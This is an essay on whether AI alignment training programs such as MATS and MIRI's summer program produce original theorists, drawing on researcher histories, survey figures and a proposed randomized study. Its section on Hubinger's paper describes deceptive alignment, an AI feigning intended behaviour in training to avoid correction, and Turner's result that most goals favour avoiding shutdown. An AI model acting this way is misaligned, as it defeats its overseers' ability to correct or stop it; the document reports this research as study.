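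Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of valuable ideas. But a Connector usually needs years to build such a record, and someone has to fund those years. One commenter on Wentworth's essay had repeatedly spent months on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. Another said they had kept trying to produce papers for too long because short grants require visible progress. For MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, funding was a bigger obstacle at the end of the program than at the beginning, although obstacles in general had become smaller.

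MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews, and found that technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. MATS suggested that producing people who can set research agendas might now be worth more than producing people to work on existing ones.

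This change is encouraging for anyone who wants to train theorists, but it is only a forecast. The two sets of answers are also not quite comparable, because the new report describes Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is closer to an original theorist than the 2024 description was. One reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up and worried that the jobs for Connectors might never appear. MATS had not formally checked, but the report's author, John Teichman, replied that the AI companies were starting to look for somebody between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste.

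In the later interviews, many organisations said they were also short of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired people who could already choose their own problems and work independently. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Some said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. If so, employers may be overlooking some potential originators because nobody has watched them work alone for long enough.

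### Whether Bob made a mistake

Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. A reviewer of the essay thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, because researchers should consider how likely a problem is to be solved. Another reader had always sympathised with the drunk, who at least has some chance of finding the keys if they are in the light.

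A commenter made the same point with an example from AI. For years, some experts on language dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that could make no progress towards real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and hardly anyone noticed the first important paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get bigger. The approach that had looked easy and unoriginal turned out to work, and the commenter thought interpretability might be similar.

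Wentworth accepted part of this. He said interpretability might be on course to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He objected to most other work on current systems because he thought it would stop being relevant once the rest of the problem was solved. He worried less about the amount of bad work, which every field has, than about the bad work being the most popular.

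Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and stick with a hopeless approach. One commenter guessed that, historically, as many alignment researchers had done this as had settled for easy approaches, citing the many agendas of leading researchers in 2018 that had made little progress since. Another argued that if very capable AI is five years away or less, companies will have time to adopt only research that fits current methods. On this view, Alice was right to leave, and it might be fine for Bob to stay. If these critics are right, the small number of MATS alumni in theory is partly a sensible response to how little time is left, and training more theorists is less urgent than Wentworth thinks.

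### Who enters the programs

Wentworth blames the shortage of able people mainly on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks these clubs bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities. The reviewer who defended tractable work said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows.

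MATS's figures largely support the reviewer. A commenter on Wentworth's essay, giving MATS's perspective, said that undergraduates made up only about 20 percent of fellows in the previous four or so programs, and that about half of the people MATS accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations had brought in the most applicants in the latest round, followed by posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. AI safety student groups had brought in fewer than any of these.

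But judged by their degrees, most fellows still fall short of Wentworth's threshold. Of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey, 20 percent had a doctorate, 40 percent had a master's as their highest degree, and 40 percent had a bachelor's. MATS said that around 10 percent of fellows were postdocs and that it wanted more of them. Wentworth cares more about knowledge than degrees, so we can't tell from these numbers how many fellows would meet his standard. They show that his description of the newcomers was inaccurate, but he could still be right that most of them know too little.

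One commenter on his essay probably met it, or soon would. The commenter was a doctoral student in field theory, a branch of physics, who wanted to contribute to alignment and would happily have worked for little money under someone with big theoretical ambitions. The only obvious route was MATS, which the student feared would lead to the kind of work Wentworth criticises. Some readers recommended MATS anyway, as a way to learn about the field and argue with people in it. Benson-Tilsen thought the program would use up the student's motivation and soon lead to writing grant applications, when the student could instead think about alignment from scratch for perhaps $30,000 a year.

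A defender of MATS disagreed about the value of its mentorship but agreed about the grants. He or she was trying to arrange one to two years of funding so that some fellows could explore without a deadline every six months. Such funding would also help show which of the two explanations for the shortage is right. If people on MATS's theory waiting list had two years of pay and good critics and still started nothing new, lack of ability would become the much more likely explanation.

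## How established theorists came to their ideas

Most MATS alumni have had only a few years to develop a theory, and few had the funding to try. Another way to judge programs is to look at how people who did originate theories came to their ideas. If they already had their main ideas when they first attended a program, it probably did more to find them than to train them. Programs deserve more credit if the ideas began at one, among people who met there.

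Shimi, at Conjecture, held up five researchers as models for Refine: Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes. They make a convenient list because Shimi was not trying to show that programs work or fail, so he had no reason to favour either side. Garrabrant and Demski also belong on it for *Embedded Agency*, as does Alex Turner, who started several lines of theory as a doctoral student.

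Other people would choose different theorists. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein could reasonably be included, and a list restricted to agent foundations would leave out Christiano and Hubinger, who mostly work on AI built with current methods. All eight published on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where people from MIRI's events were especially active, so the list may exaggerate how many original theorists had some connection with MIRI.

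| Theorist | Earlier training or work | Early involvement | Program or position | When the ideas came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | undergraduate degree, data science | studied agency before leaving his job in late 2018 | MIRI summer program, 2019 | questions before, main theory mostly after |
| Hubinger | programming, mathematics and computer science | read LessWrong, ran a student club | MIRI internship and summer program, 2018 | joint work began at the program |
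| Byrnes | job in industry | took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019 | none before he sought funding | while working alone |
| Turner | doctoral study in computational chemistry | moved into alignment in 2018 | internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2018 | first theory around the same time, others after |
| Christiano | doctorate in learning theory, 2017 | theoretical work by 2015 | OpenAI, after his doctorate | some important work before |
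| Kosoy | not established | working with MIRI by 2015 | MIRI research associate | infra-Bayesianism several years after |
| Garrabrant | not established | MIRI workshop, 2015 | the workshop, then a job at MIRI | a conjecture at the workshop, best-known work after |
| Demski | not established | working with MIRI by 2015 | MIRI research associate, then staff | *Embedded Agency* after |

The evidence on Christiano, Kosoy, Garrabrant and Demski is mostly job and publication dates, which can't show when somebody first had an idea. Christiano helped describe reflective oracles in 2015. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he finished his doctorate two years later and then went to OpenAI. He also co-founded a summer program for high school students. Kosoy and Demski did their best-known work after years of contact with MIRI. MIRI may have shaped that work, or it may have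 chosen people who were already heading towards it.

### What Wentworth brought to MIRI

Wentworth's questions about agency came from biology and finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he begins with the bacterium *E. coli*, which can find its way to a sugar cube. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. If the sugar level stays constant, the number of phosphate groups returns to normal, so the cell responds to whether the level is rising or falling.

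Biologists say that such a cell collects information, models its surroundings and makes decisions, but their mathematical models contain only chemicals acting on one another. Wentworth wanted to know how to work out the cell's goals and its picture of the world, if it has them, from the chemistry. Researchers have the same difficulty with a neural network, because they can read its numbers but cannot tell from them what it is trying to do.

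His question about markets was more mathematical. Economists think it is very hard to make easy money from a financial market. Coherence theorems suggest that a trading system nobody can drain of money must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which means giving every outcome a consistent score and choosing whatever scores highest on average. Wentworth therefore asked what a market's scores were. He eventually found a result in economics showing that a market may not have any.

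A made-up market with two traders shows how this can happen. Ann always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and one-third in Google shares, while Raj does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If Ann has a fraction w of their combined wealth, they will both be content when one Apple share trades for

(1 + w) / (2 − w) Google shares

When the traders are equally wealthy, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left Ann with 80 percent of the wealth, an Apple share is worth 1.5 Google shares. The market holds the same 300 shares in both cases, so no single set of scores for its holdings can explain both prices. The theorems implicitly assumed that a system's preferences do not depend on how it reached its current state. Wentworth concluded that the standard theory of ideal agents needed changing.

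In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth says his undergraduate courses looked much like a doctoral program. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He had written on LessWrong and researched some problems about agency before he left his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He tried several other things before settling on alignment.

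In August 2019 Wentworth attended MIRI's summer program, which gave everyone a day to write up ideas they had been thinking about. They produced 34 posts in less than 24 hours, according to *AI alignment writing day roundup 1*. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists four by Wentworth. One connected markets with logical induction, the MIRI theory in which the probabilities of unproved mathematical statements behave like prices set by traders who bet on them. He wanted to show that for every system satisfying the theory's requirements, some market of traders would produce exactly the same prices.

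MIRI also highlighted his post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. Abstraction, which is roughly the question of what information about one part of the world matters to things far away from it, became his main subject for the next couple of years. So he arrived with his questions, his background and some research already done, but developed most of his theory afterwards. The program may have helped him connect his questions with MIRI's, though he could also have read *Embedded Agency* on his own. He does not mention the program when he describes how he entered the field.

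Wentworth also disagreed with part of MIRI's approach. In *The Plan*, he argues that MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain properties, when it should have tried to understand agents in general. For example, MIRI studied agents that copy themselves by treating them as proof systems that prove things about their successors. Wentworth saw these agents as a simple model of evolution, which researchers could extend with mutations and check against living things. He still considered MIRI the best organisation for this kind of research.

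Daniel Kokotajlo published *The Commitment Races problem* on the same writing day. It describes the danger that agents will rush to bind themselves to a course of action before their rivals do. MIRI highlighted this post too. Kokotajlo may have had the idea long before he arrived, since the organisers had asked for ideas that participants were already considering. Hubinger also posted that day, two months after he and four others had published the paper that made him well known.

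### How *Risks from Learned Optimization* began

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about AI that learns a goal its developers did not intend. Hubinger explained the problem on AXRP (2021) using the example of an AI that learns to solve mazes. In training, a green arrow marks the end of every maze. The AI might learn to look for the end or for the arrow, and its developers can't tell which from its behaviour, because both goals take it to the same place. If they then put the arrow in the middle of a larger maze, an AI that learned to look for the arrow will skilfully find its way there instead of to the end.

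The paper also describes a more worrying possibility, which it calls deceptive alignment. An AI that wants arrows might realise that its developers will change its goal if it goes to the arrows during training. It would then go to the end of each maze until training was over, and pursue arrows once nobody could correct it.

Hubinger came to MIRI for a programming internship, not to work on this problem. He had written a functional programming language called Coconut, read Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, and run the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College as an undergraduate. He met people from MIRI at a conference, and they invited him to do the internship. While there, he attended the 2018 summer program, where people were talking about "optimization daemons", an earlier name for the problem of unintended goals. Hubinger became especially interested, and he and some other participants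 decided to investigate it.

That program also had a writing day, on July 10. Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, lists 28 posts, including one each by Hubinger and his later coauthors Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant. Several participants were already thinking about parts of the problem. Skalse argued that two agents can have the same source code and optimise different things. Mikulik wrote about goal-directed agents that might arise inside an idealised method of prediction. Another participant asked when misaligned "subagents" can arise in a system that has only learned to classify things. Hubinger, however, wrote about dependent type theory, a subject close to his programming work.

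The paper came out eleven months later. Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse contributed equally, and Garrabrant was the fifth author. They thanked Christiano, Demski, Leike and many others, some of whom had read earlier drafts. Soares's team received much less criticism from outsiders.

MIRI's *New paper* (2019) acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Christiano had already discussed the difference between the goal that developers select an AI for and the goal it ends up with. Hubinger and his coauthors made the problem much easier to reason about by defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or actions for ones that meet some objective. An AI that plans a route through a maze fits this definition, while one that has learned rules about when to turn left does not, even if both always reach the end in training. This definition let researchers ask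 when training would favour a system that searches, and what it would search for.

The definition also made the argument easier to criticise. Hubinger told AXRP that he was fairly confident future models would contain some kind of search. He was less sure that they would have one coherent objective, and he admitted that nobody yet had an example of a deceptive model. The paper contained no experiments or mathematical proofs, though some other people went on to work on those.

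Of the eight histories, Hubinger's gives the best evidence that a program can help start a new direction. He learned about the problem in the program and met people there who wanted to work on it with him. MIRI had invited him as a programmer, so it had not just selected someone who was already a theorist. He was clearly talented and already interested in AI risk, and he might well have come across the problem later. But he seems unlikely to have assembled much the same group of authors without the program.

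Because of the paper, Hubinger got to work with Christiano, who invited him to apply for an internship at OpenAI. According to his résumé, Hubinger joined MIRI as a research fellow in November 2019.

### Turner's doctorate and Byrnes's hobby

Turner began a doctorate in 2016 and was working on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he writes that he would rather have been expelled than miss a 2018 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. This gave him the courage to find a supervisor who would let him work on AI safety.

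At around the same time, he was looking for a way to stop an AI from causing serious side effects. On turntrout, his personal website, he recalls having coffee with a friend, going to the library, and staring at a whiteboard until he came up with an equation. Other researchers had measured an AI's impact by how much it changed the world. Turner thought that a change matters because of what it does to an agent's ability to get what it wants. A bomb that goes off in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but ruins nobody's life. In simplified form, his method scores an action as

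reward − λ × (average change in the AI's ability to achieve other goals)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The AI is thus discouraged from doing anything that would greatly increase or reduce its options. Turner's account does not make clear whether the internship contributed to this idea.

His next theory took much longer. In 2019 he became convinced that he could prove mathematically why agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. He defined power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each final outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one outcome will get 1/2 on average, while one that can choose the best of three will get 3/4. Being switched off leaves an agent with few outcomes, so for most goals it does better to stay on.

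Turner spent about two years turning this into a proper theory, and his thesis contained 281 theorems. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $30,000 grant towards the thesis. His position was therefore closer to the years of paid investigation that Benson-Tilsen proposed than to a summer program, although he still had to meet a university's requirements.

Turner later thought he had spent too much of this time deferring. He had tried to catch up with everything Yudkowsky and Christiano knew, and when a respected researcher's argument confused him, he assumed the fault was his. In 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, suggested that he draw a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner told himself he should read more papers first, which he now calls a rationalisation. He says he preferred problems with clear boundaries because proving theorems felt good. He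 behaved a lot like Wentworth's Carol, but he started new theories anyway. Avoiding the hardest problem is apparently not a reliable sign that someone can't originate ideas.

Turner's colleague Quintin Pope helped him out of the habit. In early 2022 Pope asked him why neuroscientists, who know a lot about reward in the brain, do not stimulate their own reward systems. Pope thought the answer might show how to build an AI with stable values. The two developed shard theory, which describes people and AI systems as having many goals that become active in different situations, instead of one fixed goal. At the end of that year, Turner left theory for experiments, partly because AI was advancing quickly and partly because he was tired of arguing online. He had also come to consider his whiteboard equation pointless for aligning very advanced AI. His case shows that even a successful original theorist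 can spend years on an idea that he later gives up.

Byrnes had less institutional help than any of the others whose early careers are clear. In the discussion of *How to get into independent research on alignment agency*, he says he took up alignment in March 2019 as his fourth intense internet hobby. He had a full-time job and children, and did not want to move to another city. He hoped only to learn enough to write useful comments on other people's posts. He prepared an introductory talk about the field to give his reading a purpose. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He then had different ones, which he wrote about in his spare time for about a year.

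The Long-Term Future Fund rejected Byrnes's application for full-time funding but told him what was missing. Other people passed the application around, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant. The route that worked for Byrnes was much like the one Benson-Tilsen suggested to newcomers, but Byrnes had chosen it himself.

A program that selected participants for their ambition might have turned Byrnes down. Wentworth wrote his guide for people who want to solve the biggest problems, and he doubted that such people would aim for minor contributions. Byrnes replied that he had "absolutely" been aiming for minor contributions.

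### What the programs added

Programs may help able people by giving them colleagues, a problem and an audience, an explanation that best fits Hubinger's case. Or they may attract people who would have done the work anyway, which fits Wentworth's case better. He already had his questions and had left his job, and his later work moved away from MIRI's approach.

Byrnes found an audience and some criticism without a program, but he had to wait for strangers to notice his posts and his application. Wentworth says that new researchers usually win grants through a very clear application, a reference from somebody the funders trust, or published work that shows they understand the problem. A program with a writing day can help with both the publishing and the reference. Wentworth received his first grant a few months after the summer program, though he doesn't say that the program helped. He estimates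 that somebody with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to work on alignment could be ready in a few months, instead of the year he took. So even if the people who join programs would succeed anyway, a program might save them a good deal of time.

None of these histories shows that a program supplied the underlying technical skill. Hubinger could already code, Turner had begun a doctorate, and Wentworth had studied several sciences before he attended any program. But Hubinger's history counts against Yudkowsky's standard of noticing the difficulties unprompted, because Hubinger learned about his problem from other people at a summer program and still helped to start a direction that others took up. Yudkowsky could reply that noticing the problem was the hardest step, and that he himself had already taken it. Even if that is true, a field can get new directions from people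 who did not notice the problem themselves.

Histories that begin with successful people leave out everyone who attended the same events and produced nothing. The posts from the 2018 writing day appeared under 24 names, including those of established MIRI researchers. Four of the 24 went on to write *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Another, Gietelink Oldenziel, helped propose developmental interpretability five years later. Judging the program would require finding out what became of the rest, and of anyone who attended without posting. Many of them may have been as well prepared as Hubinger and met the same people. If so, neither his preparation nor the program is enough to explain his success.

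## How much the record can prove

Even if somebody found out what became of everyone at MIRI's 2018 summer program, it would be hard to tell how well the program worked. Original theorists are so rare that a good program can easily produce none in a given year. And if a program does have impressive alumni, they might have succeeded without it.

### Rare successes in small groups

Suppose each participant in a program has the same chance p of becoming an original theorist, and one person's success makes no difference to anyone else's. Each participant fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n of them fail is

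(1 − p)^n

By Shimi's count, none of Refine's five participants succeeded. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with this, one can set the chance of five failures to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^5 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

p ≈ 0.45

At the 95 percent level, five failures cannot rule out that Refine gave each participant a 45 percent chance of becoming an original theorist, far higher than anyone expects of a program. AFFINE had 30 participants. If none of them ever starts a new direction, the same calculation gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905, so p could still be as high as 9.5 percent.

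One can also start from a plausible p and ask how large a program has to be. If p is 2 percent, the chance of no successes falls to 10 percent when

0.98^n = 0.10

n = ln 0.10 / ln 0.98 ≈ 114

A program therefore needs about 114 participants for a 90 percent chance of at least one original theorist. Refine would have needed 23 cohorts.

| Participants | Highest p consistent with no successes | Chance of no successes if p is 2% |
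|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% |
| 114 | 2.6% | 10% |

Even 2 percent may be optimistic for programs that admit beginners. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, estimates that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers of any kind. If one in ten of those researchers started a new theory, p would be between 0.5 and 1 percent, and the camp would need 230 to 460 participants for the same 90 percent chance.

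These calculations also depend on how one classifies a single person. If Gietelink Oldenziel's part in developmental interpretability counts as a success for Refine, the program had one success in five, which is consistent with any p from about 1 to 66 percent.

The assumption that participants succeed independently is also doubtful, because theorists often succeed together. *Risks from Learned Optimization* and the proposal for developmental interpretability were both joint work. In an extreme case, where participants always succeed or fail in groups of four, 114 participants amount to about 28 separate chances, and the probability of at least one success drops from 90 to about 43 percent. The program would produce as many theorists on average, but in bursts with long gaps between them. Participants can also fail together, for example if they all learn the same bad assumption from one mentor.

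### Good alumni from a program that changes nobody

In this invented example, 200 people apply to a program, and 20 of them will become original theorists whether or not they attend. The program teaches nothing, but its organisers are fairly good at spotting talent. They rank the applicants and admit the top 40.

| Rank | Result | Applicants | Future theorists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | admitted | 20 | 7 | 35% |
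| 21–40 | admitted | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 41–60 | rejected | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 61–200 | rejected | 140 | 7 | 5% |

Ten of the 40 alumni (25 percent) become original theorists, compared with about 6 percent of rejected applicants. The organisers could truthfully advertise that their alumni are four times as likely to succeed, even though the applicants who were barely admitted do no better than those who were narrowly rejected and were nearly as promising. If the program had doubled people's chances, 30 percent of the barely admitted group would have succeeded.

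A comparison with near-misses works best if luck largely decides who falls on which side of the cutoff, and in AI safety it may. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports how an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior people they had met before 2021. The researcher scored each person's current promise out of ten, then guessed what score they would have given when they met, so the early scores may be wrong. Most scores fell between 5 and 8, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large for such a narrow range. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". An organiser who ranks two applicants 40th and 41st therefore has little reason to trust the order.

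No alignment program seems to have published such a comparison. An evaluation specialist who examined 17 AI safety talent programs found that none had reported what happened to its rejected applicants, although all 17 score applicants and have their contact details. Another program, ML4Good, has since said it will try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

MATS could start by comparing the theory applicants it admitted for summer 2026 with those it put on the waiting list. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants that summer had applied before, so some people on the waiting list will probably get in later, and the comparison would have to account for them. Studying people near the admission line would also reveal little about the strongest participants, which matters if a program does most of its good by helping two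 or three exceptional people.

### The doctors who applied to avoid Vietnam

The closest thing to such a study comes from American medicine. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2020), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, examined a program that brought recent medical graduates to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for two or three years of research. The program counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War it drew many doctors who otherwise had little interest in research. The study compared doctors who attended with applicants who reached the interviews but did not attend. This was possible only because in 2015 an archivist found boxes of index cards for the second group, which historians had thought were lost.

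Between 1965 and 1975, 3,075 men reached the interviews and 1,929 attended the program. After their training, 69 percent of attendees took research jobs, compared with 46 percent of the others. Attendees published about twice as many papers over their careers as the others did, and seven attendees won Nobel prizes, while none of the others did. If the program and its selection had made no difference, the chance of all seven prizes going to attendees would have been about 4 percent.

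Selection explains part of the gap. The men who attended were more likely to have a doctorate or publications already, and they had applied to more NIH institutes, which may mean they were keener. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared them with non-attendees who had similar records. The attendees were still twice as likely to choose a research career, and their odds of winning a Nobel prize or one of a few other honours were over 70 percent higher. This method cannot adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how well someone talked about science in the interview. But some admissions decisions were close to arbitrary. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel prize, thought he got in because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

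This is good evidence that a few years among excellent researchers can turn capable people into scientists. It is weaker evidence about originality, since only about one attendee in 275 won a Nobel prize. The attendees also kept the NIH's way of working, which moved back and forth between patients and the laboratory, for the rest of their careers. Shimi feared that apprentices in alignment would likewise keep the approach they were taught. The NIH's approach was a good one, but nobody can be sure that the approach taught to an alignment apprentice is.

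### How long to wait

Shimi assessed Refine too early to take account of developmental interpretability, and anyone assessing MIRI's 2018 summer program after a few weeks would have missed *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A MATS staff member has written that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, usually take six to eighteen months.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that people who are going to start a new theory do so five years after their program on average, and are equally likely to do it in any month until then. The share who have done it after t years is

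1 − e^(−t/5)

which is about 2 percent after one month, 18 percent after a year and 63 percent after five years. If 2 percent of participants will eventually become original theorists, only about 0.4 percent will have done so within a year. A program that wanted a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one by then would need more than 600 participants instead of 114.

Early results can also overstate success. The share of the NIH's attendees who worked in research fell from 69 percent in their first jobs to 52 percent in their last, and Turner later gave up on his first theory. Past delays may be a poor guide to future ones, because AI can now do much of the technical work that follows a good question. Many people in the field also doubt they have ten years to wait for an answer.

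### Who decides what counts as progress

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that the alignment field was not making real progress and would be unable to recognise it if it happened. If he is right, a new direction that others build on may just be a popular mistake, and counting such directions is a poor way to judge whether a program worked.

Mentors' ratings don't solve this problem, because they can't distinguish a fellow who is good at extending the mentor's work from one who might replace it. MATS asks its mentors to score fellows on four qualities, but the scores mostly rise and fall together, and a single factor explains 60 to 70 percent of the variation. MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor who is impressed by a fellow tends to score that fellow higher on everything.

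*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence of how far alignment researchers agree with one another. Ten researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched other researchers' preferences 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, they matched 49 percent of the time overall, but 68 percent when the first researcher felt strongly confident.

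To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other experts would agree with the preferred answer on 77 percent of them. A more direct check, possible for 50 of the pairs, gave 83 percent. The 77 percent therefore measures how often experts agree in the clearest cases, not how often they agree about proposals in general. The best AI model in the study, Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60 percent of the time, so AI can't yet replace human judges here.

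All the proposals were for experiments rather than theory. They were based on human proposals on three topics, which were safeguards against misbehaving AI, deliberately flawed models for researchers to study, and ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people. The ten researchers were also experimentalists, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They disagreed most often because they expected different results (23 percent of cases) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21 percent). An experiment can eventually show who was right about the results, but theorists often have no such experiment, so they probably agree even less.

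Theorists may agree more about individual arguments than about whole research directions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They reasoned that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true may still agree on whether an objection to it works.

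One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique at or near 0 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters scored it between 0.95 and 1.

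This example was easier than most alignment arguments, and the raters were a small group who discussed their larger disagreements. One of them rated nearly all the critiques, and most critiques had no second rater. But the method suggests a way to judge would-be theorists before anyone knows whether their theories are right, by testing whether they can find the flaw in an argument and whether their own arguments survive criticism.

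Agreement among judges would not be enough to answer Yudkowsky, because they could all be making the same mistake. A convincing test would need some judges he trusts and some the programs trust.

### A study that could change minds

Such a test could use a two-year residency for theorists, run by several programs together. Applicants would first write an essay on an alignment plan of their choice and why it might fail, with no hints about what to look for. This would record what they notice before anyone trains them. Mentors would then approve 60 applicants a year whom they would be happy to teach, and a lottery would divide them equally into three groups:

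- The residents would get a salary, a mentor, a cohort and regular criticism.
- The grant holders would get the same salary and work however they liked.
- The unfunded group would get neither, but could take jobs or join other programs.

After three years of admissions, each group would have 60 people. This seems feasible, since MATS's mentors ranked 75 theory applicants for a single summer. At $50,000 a year each, salaries for the 120 paid participants would total $12 million. Comparing residents with grant holders would show what the training added, and comparing grant holders with the unfunded group would show what money and time added. Everyone would be counted in the group the lottery assigned them to, even if they later joined another program.

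The same MATS staff member has objected to random admission because mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and the field may not have enough time left to risk weakening a cohort. In this design, mentors would never have to take anyone they had not approved. They could also admit a few outstanding applicants without the lottery and leave them out of the comparison.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth would choose three judges, and MATS and PIBBSS would choose another three. At the end of the two years, and again five years after entry, the judges would read each participant's best idea without knowing the person's name or group. They would decide whether it was a new direction worth a year of another good researcher's time, voting before and after discussion. The organisers would mix in some arguments with known flaws to check whether the judges noticed them. The judges might still guess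 who wrote some of the papers. Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often tell when an AI had written a critique.

Before admitting anyone, the organisers would try the judging on existing unpublished work. This trial would require very few resources. If the two sets of judges agreed no more often than they would by chance, the study should stop there. That result would support Yudkowsky's claim that the field cannot recognise progress.

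If 10 percent of the grant holders had an idea that passed, a study of this size would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent among the residents. It would be too small to measure directly whether more of the residents became original theorists, because detecting an increase from 2 to 4 percent would take about 1,100 people in each group. The organisers should still check after ten years whether unconnected researchers had built on anyone's ideas, but treat the count as supporting evidence. The two-year results would arrive between two and four years after the study began.

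None of the parties has made predictions about this study, but their arguments suggest what they should expect.

| Party | Expected result after two years |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | almost nobody passes in any group, and anyone who does had already written an unusually good entry essay |
| Wentworth | years of technical study predict success much better than the residency does |
| Benson-Tilsen | grant holders do at least as well as residents, because they defer less to mentors |
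| Defenders of programs | residents do clearly better than grant holders with similar entry essays |

If both sets of judges passed many more residents than grant holders, the sceptics would have good reason to think that programs can teach at least part of the ability. If the residents and grant holders did equally well, and both did much better than the unfunded group, the defenders should accept that the money had mattered and the mentoring had not. If all three groups did equally badly, even two years of good support would not have been enough, and finding people who already have the ability would look like a better use of money. It is also possible that only the judges chosen by MATS and PIBBSS would see an improvement. The two sides would then still disagree about training, but they could argue about particular ideas instead of the reputations of programs.
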